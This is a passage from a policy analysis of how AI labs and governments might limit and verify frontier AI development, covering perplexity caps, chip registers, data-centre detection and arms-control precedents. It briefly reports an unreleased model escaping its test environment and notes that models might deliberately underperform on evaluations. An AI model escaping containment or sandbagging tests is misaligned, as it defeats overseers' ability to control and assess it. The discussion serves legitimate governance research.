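The penalty *F* can include losses other than a fine. In the example, these would have to total at least $101 million on top of the $1 million fine. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that is less than two days' sales. A government could impose such a loss by briefly suspending sales or cancelling public contracts, and losing access to advanced chips could cost the company far more. But a government might hesitate to punish a company it depended on for defence, and a foreign government would have reason to doubt that the penalty would be imposed.

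Reputation seems to be a weaker deterrent. Siddiqui reports that less than two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, people were using Astra so heavily that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. This is only one case, and customers might punish a cover-up more severely than an admitted accident. But if they punished every admission, honest companies would lose business for reporting their mistakes, which would give dishonest ones more reason to hide theirs.

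### The exchange over capability limits

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would loosen the limits as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future.

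Their suggested measure is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. A model that typically gives a probability of one in four to the word that actually comes next has a perplexity of 4, the same uncertainty as a choice between four equally likely words. Lower scores are better. Researchers often report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 1.39 in this example.

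Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but objected that loss misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants.

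Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, also worry that developers could game a perplexity limit. They point out that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its score could stay within the limit. They still think the limit would do some good, though less than other ways of slowing development. Pachocki himself had acknowledged that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture progress after pretraining.

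Companies may prefer one measure to another for selfish reasons. For example, a limit on pretraining favours whichever company gets more from reinforcement learning. Kaplan's objections have technical merit regardless of Anthropic's interests, but a rival could suspect a selfish motive behind any counterproposal.

Even with a better measure, limits would need checks and penalties. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without checks or penalties, the left side of the compliance formula is zero, and only reputation and good faith hold back a company that could gain by cheating.

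### Are the companies willing to coordinate?

Proposals alone cannot show whether a company wants everyone to slow down or only its rivals, because it could publish the same proposal either way. Actions that put a company at a disadvantage are better evidence. In August 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI also says that in September it paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost".

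These pauses are evidence that a company will sometimes slow down alone. They were less costly than a pause in sales, though, because OpenAI could keep selling Astra and could use chips that were not training a new model to serve customers waiting for capacity.

Anthropic's record is also mixed. Amodei called for pacing the frontier in September, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced a plan to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors. But METR estimated in November that Anthropic was itself speeding up, and Anthropic withheld evidence that might have helped its competitors speed up too. A company that would slow down if others did might act this way, but so might one that would keep racing regardless.

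Some employees seem more worried than their employers' policies suggest. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. The report does not establish how common these views are, but the views could make it easier for managers to defend a pause inside the companies.

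Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would reduce revenue and protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but a company could still use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, and rivals and foreign governments would know less about how far ahead it was. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A limit that applied only to releases could therefore let the race continue and make it harder for outsiders to see.

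Even if the American laboratories trusted each other, they could not bind Alibaba or other foreign competitors. Agreements between rivals to hold back products can also break competition law, so the companies might need their government's approval before coordinating.

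## What inspectors could check

Companies cannot bind their foreign rivals, but governments could agree on a limit and make their own companies obey it. Each government would then want to know whether the other side was complying. To verify a cap on frontier training, inspectors would need to find out where the AI chips are and whether anyone is using them for a training run above the cap. If the agreement also depended on what models can do, inspectors would need to check whether reported test results are authentic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys the methods for each of these tasks.

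In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into checking what a country declares and looking for what it leaves out. They point out that a cheat will choose the violation inspectors are least likely to catch, so the weakest check largely determines how strong the whole system is. Suppose inspectors would catch a false report about a known data centre nine times in ten, but a hidden data centre only three times in ten. In the simple repeated game described earlier, the lower figure is the one that matters, and it raises the weight each party must give to the next round from 0.53 to 0.77.

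### Counting chips

The simplest method is a register. Each country lists its AI chips with their owners and locations, and inspectors visit the data centres to check. Inspectors can check a random sample instead of every chip. If 5 per cent of the chips on a site's list were missing, inspectors who looked for 60 chips picked at random from the list would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1 per cent were missing, they would have to look for about 300 to have the same chance. Cameras and guarded exits could show whether chips left between visits. The START nuclear treaty between Washington and Moscow set a precedent for such continuous monitoring.

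New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all advanced logic chips, and that only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need. Inspectors could count chips at the factory and follow each one to its data centre.

Nobody kept such records for the chips that already exist. The research group Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but has located only about 15 per cent of them. It used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments that opened their records could account for many more. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million would still be missing.

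Chips could also help prove where they are. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The method fails if someone extracts the key, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could protect it from a determined state.

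### Searching for undeclared sites

A register covers only what countries declare. To find other sites, governments can look for buildings that use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws about 10 megawatts. It fits into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres but needs cooling equipment that usually serves much larger buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten note that 43 per cent of American commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. In one test, software that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four of the smaller ones.

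Electricity records have similar limits. Somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit. But between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than a tenth of a megawatt, and millions of ordinary commercial customers use about that much. Inspectors also cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation using power data alone. Ansari found no published study of how often this kind of monitoring would raise a false alarm.

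These figures are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think one at the top of that range would be hard to hide. Scher and Thiergart therefore advise governments to track chips from the factory rather than rely on finding secret buildings. If every new chip were registered, searchers would only have to find chips made before the agreement.

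### Does AI development leave a footprint?

Koonin thinks inspectors would have nothing to inspect. A nuclear weapons programme needs large industrial plants and special materials. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but DNA suppliers can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and large trials leave traces. He argues that AI development has no "unique observable footprint". For example, he says that training a model with 70 billion parameters (weights) on rented chips would be indistinguishable from running a weather forecast.

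A visible facility can help inspectors even if it has more than one possible use. Uranium enrichment can supply power stations as well as bombs, and inspectors tell the difference by going inside the plant. A large data centre likewise gives inspectors a place to visit, even if nobody can tell from a satellite what its chips are calculating.

The size of the training run matters more. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Koonin's model would therefore take about 6 × 10^24 operations to train on 15 trillion tokens. That is about a sixteenth of a cap set at 10^26, so the run would be legal and inspectors would not need to find it.

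The table shows what larger and smaller runs would require. It assumes that an H100 can perform 10^15 operations per second and that training uses 40 per cent of this capacity.

| H100s | Power | What a satellite could see | Time for 10^26 operations | Time for 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large cooling plant | 1 month | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment unusual for the building's size | 9.5 months | 3 days |
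| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling equipment like a hospital's or hotel's | 8 years | 1 month |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 79 years | 9.5 months |

A country would need about 8,000 H100s to exceed a cap of 10^26 FLOP within a year, which is close to the size that satellites can reliably detect. The reply to Koonin is therefore mostly right for caps this high or higher, but Koonin is mostly right about a cap of 10^24, because outsiders would struggle to see a site large enough to break it. An agreement with a cap that low would depend on the chip register and access to small sites.

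Existing proposals would set very different limits on training. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, two would ban training runs above 10^27 operations, while the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban them above 10^24 and monitor clusters with as little computing power as 16 H100s. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several sites, so inspectors might have to check smaller sites even under a high cap.

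Koonin would still accept narrow bans, for example on AI-enabled attacks on nuclear command systems, partly because he considers them easier to verify, but they may be harder. A specialised model can need much less compute than a frontier model, and *Verification for International AI Governance* expects detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain difficult to verify even after five years of serious effort. Koonin's best example, the screening of DNA orders, avoids this problem because inspectors can check the DNA suppliers without seeing anyone's AI.

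### Working out what known chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, the operator can show that no forbidden run took place by accounting for how the chips were used. Under the assumptions in the table, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. A site with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours in a year, so inspectors would have to account for at least 92 per cent of them to rule out such a run. If the cap were 10^24 operations, they would have to account for more than 99.9 per cent. A lower cap is therefore harder to verify, even at sites that inspectors can enter.

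Inspectors could check a declared training job by repeating parts of it. During training, the operator saves the model's weights at intervals and records the data used in each interval. Inspectors choose some intervals at random, redo the calculations and compare the resulting weights with the saved ones. If the records for a tenth of the intervals were false, 30 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. But Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might be able to fake records that pass, and researchers are still developing tests to catch this.

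Inspectors would also need computers that both sides trust, because the records contain the developer's most valuable secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes a neutral data centre that the parties would build, maintain and guard together. It would run the checks and release only the results.

AI chips could produce some of the records themselves. Some can already block unapproved software and sign a statement about what they ran. Such records would give inspectors the most detailed view of a chip's work, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips' security features would withstand a determined state. Hardware flaws are also hard to repair after manufacture, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Ansari cites an estimate that chips that securely count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another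 four years to become widespread.

Separate devices could monitor the chips that data centres already have. One such device sits on a network cable and stores a short code, called a hash, computed from the data that passes through. The hash doesn't reveal the data, but if the operator later shows inspectors different data, the hash will not match. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies this idea to the link between a data centre and the outside world, which avoids monitoring each chip or server separately. Inspectors would still have to work out what the records meant, and the method does not address undeclared sites.

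Inspectors could also use power sensors. If the chips used more electricity than the declared jobs required, they were probably running something else as well. Software can also use power and network data to distinguish AI training from other work. Ansari describes a classifier that recognised training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, which counts against Koonin's claim that nobody could tell training from a weather forecast. However, if training runs are rare, most of the jobs such a classifier flags will be false alarms. Suppose that ten of 1,000 jobs are training runs, and that the classifier mislabels 5 per cent of training runs and 5 per cent of other jobs. It would flag about 59 jobs, of which only nine or ten would be training runs. Researchers have also not systematically tested such classifiers against operators who try to mislead them.

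Inspectors could instead check that the chips are wired in a way that makes a large training run impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of about 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. A group could answer users' text questions, but it could not exchange data with other groups fast enough to train a large model efficiently. Inspectors could confirm the wiring by examining the cables and network equipment, without seeing any code. However, the limits might also block services that generate images or video, and better training methods could make the limits obsolete. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, although these are much smaller than frontier models.

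If none of these methods gives enough assurance, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require operators to switch the chips off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. Checking that a chip is off is much easier than verifying what a running chip is doing, but switching the chips off would also stop every useful service that runs on them.

### Checking a reported evaluation

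Some agreements might limit what models can do instead of how much compute goes into them. A government might promise, for example, not to release a model that fails a safety test for dangerous biological knowledge. Inspectors would then need to know that the developer had tested the right model and reported the true result.

A protected area on a chip could help with both. The developer supplies the model, the inspectors supply the test questions, and the chip runs only code that both sides have approved. Neither side sees the other's secrets. The chip also computes a hash of the model's weights, which inspectors can compare with the hash of the model the developer later deploys. The UK AI Security Institute has tried a confidential evaluation of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit. Scher and Thiergart consider the problem largely solved in principle, but they are not confident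 that existing chips are secure enough for use between rival states. Until chips are secure enough, inspectors could watch the tests alongside the developer's researchers, though this would put the developer's secrets at greater risk.

A matching hash shows that two models are the same, but not that the developer has no stronger model in reserve or that the test measured everything the model could do. A developer might not try hard to bring out a model's abilities, and some models might deliberately underperform. Results can be hard to interpret even when a test is conducted honestly, and better chip security would not have let METR determine whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research.

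### Asking the people involved

Employees may know about violations that no sensor can detect. An agreement could protect whistleblowers, for example by guaranteeing them asylum, and allow inspectors to interview staff. These methods need no new technology and can reveal almost any kind of violation, including a hidden data centre or a faked test.

Baker and colleagues caution that the success of whistleblowing would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal they were. Suppose each person who knew had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance of at least one report that year would be 92 per cent if 500 people knew, but only 22 per cent if 50 did. Real employees influence one another, and a state could select them for loyalty or threaten their families, so the true chances might be much lower. Whistleblowers are more likely to expose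 a large training project than a small team misusing a finished model.

National intelligence agencies can look for the same violations without the other government's permission, but they may be unable to share their evidence without exposing their sources. A third country would then have to take the accusation on trust.

### How soon could inspectors start?

Scher and Thiergart estimated how long it would take to design and deploy each method. They rated a method's feasibility as high if they knew of no major technical obstacle, and as medium if it needed some innovation that fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year.

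| Method | What it would show | State of the method | Feasibility and time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns the declared chips and where they are | Possible with existing technology | High, under 1 year |
| On-site chip counts | Whether the declared chips are there | Possible now, with access | High, under 1 year |
| Timed replies from chips | A chip's rough location | Needs secure keys | High, 2–4 years |
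| Satellite images | Large sites, but not what they do | In use | High, under 1 year |
| Re-running samples | Whether declared training took place | Research protocols | Medium, 1–5 years |
| Secure monitoring devices attached to chips | What the chips did | Early designs | Medium, 2–5 years |
| Slow links between groups of chips | That the groups cannot easily train a model together | Existing equipment, with small changes | High, under 1 year |
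| Secure evaluations | That the tested model is the one in use | Limited pilots | Medium, 1–4 years |
| Whistleblower programmes | Many kinds of violation | Possible now | High, under 1 year |

These estimates, from November 2024, assume worldwide political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the figures. The harder methods were still immature in April 2026, when Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms. The mechanisms that treaties would need most, such as secure counters on chips and proof of what a training run involved, were among the least ready.

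*Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computation today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. It seems more pessimistic than Scher and Thiergart mainly because it assumes that states will insist on protecting their secrets. Scher and Thiergart would make up for missing technology by letting inspectors read code and work inside data centres. Limited inspections could therefore begin soon if governments tolerated intrusion, but checks that protect secrets would take years.

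The two reports also differ on how soon monitoring devices that sit outside the AI chips could be ready. Scher and Thiergart estimate two to five years for one such design, whereas *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests that some devices might take as little as several months. The longer estimate is safer for planning because nobody has yet shown how difficult or expensive it would be to deploy such devices at scale.

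Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification that governments could combine: features inside chips, network recorders, power and other physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If each layer had an independent 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, any three together would catch 87.5 per cent of violations and all six would catch 98 per cent. The combined rate would be lower if the layers shared a weakness. For example, a small, loyal team could defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews.

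### Why a compute threshold ages

Better training methods make a cap on compute less effective, as the earlier example of a tenfold safety buffer showed. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a run of 10^26 operations will achieve after two years what once took 9 × 10^26. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year, based on a 2024 study. The table shows the effect of rates in that range and of a faster rate of ten times a year.

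| Yearly gain in efficiency | What 10^26 operations can do after two years | How long a tenfold safety buffer lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | What once took 4 × 10^26 | 3.3 years |
| 3 times | What once took 9 × 10^26 | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | What once took 3.6 × 10^27 | 1.3 years |
| 10 times | What once took 10^28 | 1 year |

The faster rate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compares newer models with older ones of similar ability that used more compute. The yearly reductions in compute ranged from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. The comparison uses few models, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable.

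*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that small training runs of 10^16 operations, far below any proposed cap, may have become only 20 times as efficient over a decade, or about 1.35 times a year. An earlier estimate for the decade was 22,000-fold, or about 2.7 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, a single change in model design accounted for 72 per cent of the gains measured at 2023 compute levels. If progress comes in jumps like this, a cap that tightened by a fixed percentage each year could be too strict for several years and then too loose.

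Progress may also have sped up since researchers made these estimates. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though that finding covers more than training efficiency. If efficiency also began to improve twice as fast, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold.

If methods become three times as efficient each year, a cap meant to keep a given ability out of reach would have to fall from 10^26 operations to 10^24 in about four years. If they become six times as efficient each year, it would have to fall that far in about two and a half. Chips' performance per watt is also growing by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Together with a threefold yearly improvement in methods, that would mean a run that once needed a 100-megawatt site could be done at a 1-megawatt site after about three years. The reply to Koonin therefore weakens as an agreement ages.

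Baker and colleagues accept that inspectors probably cannot indefinitely prevent access to a fixed amount of compute or a specific AI ability. They think verification should focus on frontier AI, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. If governments needed more time, they could also limit the manufacture of AI chips or the large experiments that lead to better training methods, though this would be costly.

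The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, so a threshold that covers only the frontier will soon cover many less advanced models too. Ansari cites a proposal to raise it to 10^26. Regulators have to raise the threshold over time if they want to focus on the frontier, but lower it if they want to keep a particular ability out of reach. The EU also relies on developers to report their own compute, with no independent technical check.

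### After training

A training cap also doesn't cover what developers do with a model after training it. They can improve its results by letting it do more computation on each question, and they can adapt it to new tasks with much less compute than the original training. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues therefore sets a separate limit of 10^23 operations for training that modifies an existing model. A rule on use would be harder to check, since inspectors would have to know where every copy of the model was running. Scher and Thiergart favour keeping the weights in a few closely guarded data centres, but securing those against the most capable states could take many years.

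Inspectors could not find every copy of a model whose weights are already public, and people can run some of the smaller ones on a laptop. An agreement could still restrict new releases. It could also restrict large-scale use of models already released, because serving millions of people or running thousands of automated hackers requires many chips. Inspectors might notice a data centre running many copies, but they would have little chance of finding one person running a single copy at home.

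## Why states resist inspection even when it works

An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre may also learn how the site is guarded, where its power comes from and which military projects use it. A government with nothing to hide about its training runs may still not want a rival to see all that. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. A state could remove the fear of secret cheating, which is the usual explanation for the lack of agreements, by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. It usually refuses because access that proves compliance also reveals secrets a rival could exploit. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off, and Dafoe's handbook chapter *AI Governance* describes it as a core obstacle to escaping an AI race.

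### A minimum and a maximum

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm in secret and a second state watches it. The watching state can offer a settlement or take a costly step, such as attacking or building up its own arms. The watched state decides whether to admit inspectors, who make cheating easier to detect but may also improve the watching state's chances in a conflict.

A simplified version shows the two conditions an agreement has to meet. Suppose a state gains *g* if it cheats undetected and loses *l* if it is caught. Cheating has no expected benefit if the chance of detection is at least *g*/(*g* + *l*). With *g* = 3 and *l* = 2, this minimum is 60 per cent.

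The watching state must also prefer the agreement to an attack. Suppose an attack would leave it *c* worse off if it had learned nothing from inspections, and that inspections that detect cheating with probability *τ* make the attack more attractive by *sτ*. The state will then keep the agreement only if *τ* is no more than *c*/*s*. The table assumes that *c* = 2.

| Situation | Lowest detection rate that deters cheating | Highest rate that is safe for the inspected state | Is an agreement possible? |
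|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections reveal few secrets (*s* = 2.5) | 60% | 80% | Yes |
| Inspections reveal many secrets (*s* = 5) | 60% | 40% | No |
| Few secrets, but cheating is very tempting (*g* = 18) | 90% | 80% | No |
| No secrets (*s* = 0), and cheating is very tempting | 90% | No limit | Yes |

Surprisingly, in the full model, an agreement is possible however much a state could gain by cheating, as long as inspections reveal no secrets (last row). With good enough monitoring, the watching state would notice a violation at once and could respond just as it would have without an agreement. The prospect of a decisive lead in AI would therefore not by itself rule out a deal. But this assumes that keeping the agreement does not slow the response, and a state that had switched off its own chips might respond more slowly than one that had kept racing.

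### Palaces, battleships and missile factories

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman believe that the 2003 war would not have happened without this trade-off between transparency and security. That is hard to prove, but the case shows that a state may refuse inspection for reasons other than cheating.

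States sometimes resist inspection to hide a weakness. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could watch a battleship under construction for years. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, and Britain objected to them partly because they would have seen how little it had. The head of the navy worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", since France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. A government could have a similar reason to keep inspectors out if its AI laboratories were further behind than its rivals believed.

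Negotiators can sometimes ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, whose mobile launchers made them hard to track by satellite. It later decided it could not accept such inspections itself, because Soviet inspectors might see American stealth technology and radar. The two sides eventually agreed on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals opposed inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence.

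Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. The trade-off therefore arose in some very large arms races, but this figure does not measure how much of the arming the trade-off caused.

### Missile silos, biotechnology and data centres

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains the differences with two variables, which it applies to 24 military technologies. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and when it is low, inspectors have to look more closely. Integration is how widely armed forces and civilian industry use the technology, and when it is high, inspectors who look closely will see many things unrelated to the agreement.

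| Technology | Can observers tell military from civilian use? | How widely is it used? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos, from about 1970 | Easily | For a few purposes | Limits, at first without inspections |
| Production of nuclear material | With difficulty | For a few purposes | Limits with intrusive inspections |
| Warships | Easily | For many purposes | Limits checked by national intelligence |
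| Biotechnology, since the 1950s | With difficulty | For many purposes | A ban without inspections |
| AI data centres | With difficulty | For many purposes | Vaynman and Volpe expect limits on AI to fail |

A technology can move from one category to another. In 1964, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States therefore wanted inspections to verify a freeze on missiles, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos while the space rockets still stood on open launch pads, and the two countries agreed to limit missiles without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe stress that missiles and space rockets had become easier to tell apart. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, governments could make AI easier to inspect by keeping military work out of the data centres they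 open to inspectors.

Coe and Vaynman's pessimism about AI goes beyond their evidence. They studied only weapons and the vehicles that carry them, and left out technologies that only improve other weapons, as AI often does. A cap on training would also apply to both military and civilian developers, so inspectors would not have to judge what a model was for. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the 1920s and 1930s, a ban on all motor vehicles, which would have been much easier to verify than a ban on military ones but might have cost the civilian economy too much. A cap on the largest training runs would cost far less than a ban on AI.

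Data centres are therefore easier to inspect than biotechnology if the agreement concerns the size of training runs. But secrets are no easier to protect during these inspections, because the same building may run software for a hospital, a bank and an intelligence agency.

### Three inspections or seven?

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were close to banning all nuclear tests, but they disagreed about how often inspectors could visit. Both could detect tests in the atmosphere and the oceans from outside the other's borders. An underground test was harder to identify because seismometers could not always distinguish it from an earthquake. In 1959, according to the arms control specialist Pierce Corden, scientists had also described how a country could cheat by exploding a bomb in a large cavity to weaken the seismic signal. In its 1962 proposal, the United States insisted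 on seismic stations on Soviet territory and on-site inspections of suspicious tremors.

The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year. He had written to President Kennedy on 19 December 1962, and Kennedy replied nine days later, in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, that he hoped Khrushchev's suggestions would help start them towards agreement. Khrushchev seems to have thought Washington had already hinted it would accept three. In April 1963, the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* in Moscow instructed the ambassador to say, if asked, that the United States had never meant to suggest it would accept two to four.

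By then, Washington had reduced its demand to ten and then seven. According to *Towards a Test Ban*, a newspaper article from March 1963, the US government thought it needed seven to guard against secret tests below five kilotons. The Soviet Union would not go above three. In a 1985 book for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Allan Krass wrote that Moscow regarded attempts to verify military activities before disarmament as little better than espionage, while Washington regarded promises to disarm without controls as empty. He thought both sides were sincere.

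Neither number followed from the science. Suppose seismologists could not identify the cause of 50 tremors a year, and five of those were secret tests. If inspectors picked tremors at random, three visits would have a 28 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 55 per cent chance. Reaching 95 per cent would take 22 visits. Inspectors could do better by visiting the most suspicious sites, but somebody would still have to decide what chance of detection was high enough.

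The treaty the two countries signed with Britain that August left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspection. Both superpowers kept testing underground for decades.

### What counts as "adequate"

In *The Politics of Verification*, the political scientist Nancy Gallagher studied negotiations over nuclear tests from Eisenhower's presidency to Clinton's. She found that American assumptions about verification shaped domestic debate in ways that hindered stable agreements. The argument over hiding tests in underground cavities is an example. Opponents of a ban could assume that a cheating state would find suitable rock, dig the cavity unnoticed and contain the debris. Supporters could stress how difficult this would be. Both sides used technical evidence, but they disagreed about how much risk was tolerable.

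Governments can also change the standard that verification must meet. In the 1970s, the United States required "adequate" verification. The Reagan administration replaced this with "effective" verification, which put more emphasis on on-site inspection, as the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* explains. *The politics of verification* (1993), a journal article with the same title as Gallagher's book, concludes that further limits on testing were blocked mainly because several US administrations were unwilling to accept them, not because verification was difficult.

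Coe and Vaynman instead think domestic opponents succeed mainly because the trade-off prevents governments from accepting inspections strict enough to reassure those opponents. This explanation fits the first missile negotiations of the 1980s, but the 1993 article suggests that some opponents would have found reasons to object to almost any system.

A demand for stricter verification can still be sincere, since a government with more to lose from a missed violation has good reason to want a better chance of detecting one. Experts would struggle to agree even on which existing treaty is the strictest. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre, scored 31 arms control agreements on six features, such as how intrusive inspections could be and how independent the inspectors were. Its online tool lets users change the weight of each feature, which changes the ranking of the treaties.

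### Daley's feedback loop

Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that these problems would worsen one another in AI. He imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare every training run above a certain size. Each side fears espionage, so it limits what inspectors can see. This leaves doubts about compliance, which domestic opponents use to demand stricter checks. Those checks require more access, which increases the fear of espionage.

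AI could speed up this cycle because the software that finds a forbidden training run can also find secrets in the compliance records. A series of reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs large experiments. Records of broken chips might show how reliable a country's computing would be in a crisis. Each government would also have to consider what a rival's future AI systems could learn from data collected today.

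Daley concludes that a better monitor can leave less room for agreement. In the simplified model above, this happens only if AI's ability to extract secrets improves faster than its ability to detect cheating. If inspectors could learn twice as much about both secrets and cheating from the same data, they could ask for half as much data and the trade-off would be unchanged. Stored data is a stronger reason to worry, because old records may keep revealing secrets long after they are useful for verification. The cycle can also reverse, as it did in the missile negotiations when both sides eventually accepted less access and some remaining doubt.

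### Revealing compliance and little else

Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means that monitoring should separate evidence of compliance from other information and let the inspected state check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The sensor at the missile factory did something similar with a physical object.

A trusted third party could also act as the filter by seeing everything and reporting only whether a state had complied. Coe and Vaynman suggest this but note that a rival might infiltrate the third party, as the CIA reportedly did in Iraq. Two rivals have seldom relied on a third party for verification. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Who Watches?* found that in bilateral agreements, the parties inspected each other under 58 of 61 verification mechanisms.

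Cryptography might make a trusted go-between unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ann wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two balls have different colours. Ben hides the balls behind his back, decides whether to swap them and shows them again, and Ann says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After enough rounds, Ben is convinced that the colours differ, but he hasn't learned what colour either ball is.

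*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applies this idea to AI. A company publishes a hash of its model's weights and sends each answer with a proof that the model with that hash produced it. The user learns nothing about the weights. In principle, a developer could similarly prove that a declared training run stayed below a cap. Ben Harack argued in Lawfare in April 2026 that such techniques could let the United States and China verify a treaty without giving up their secrets.

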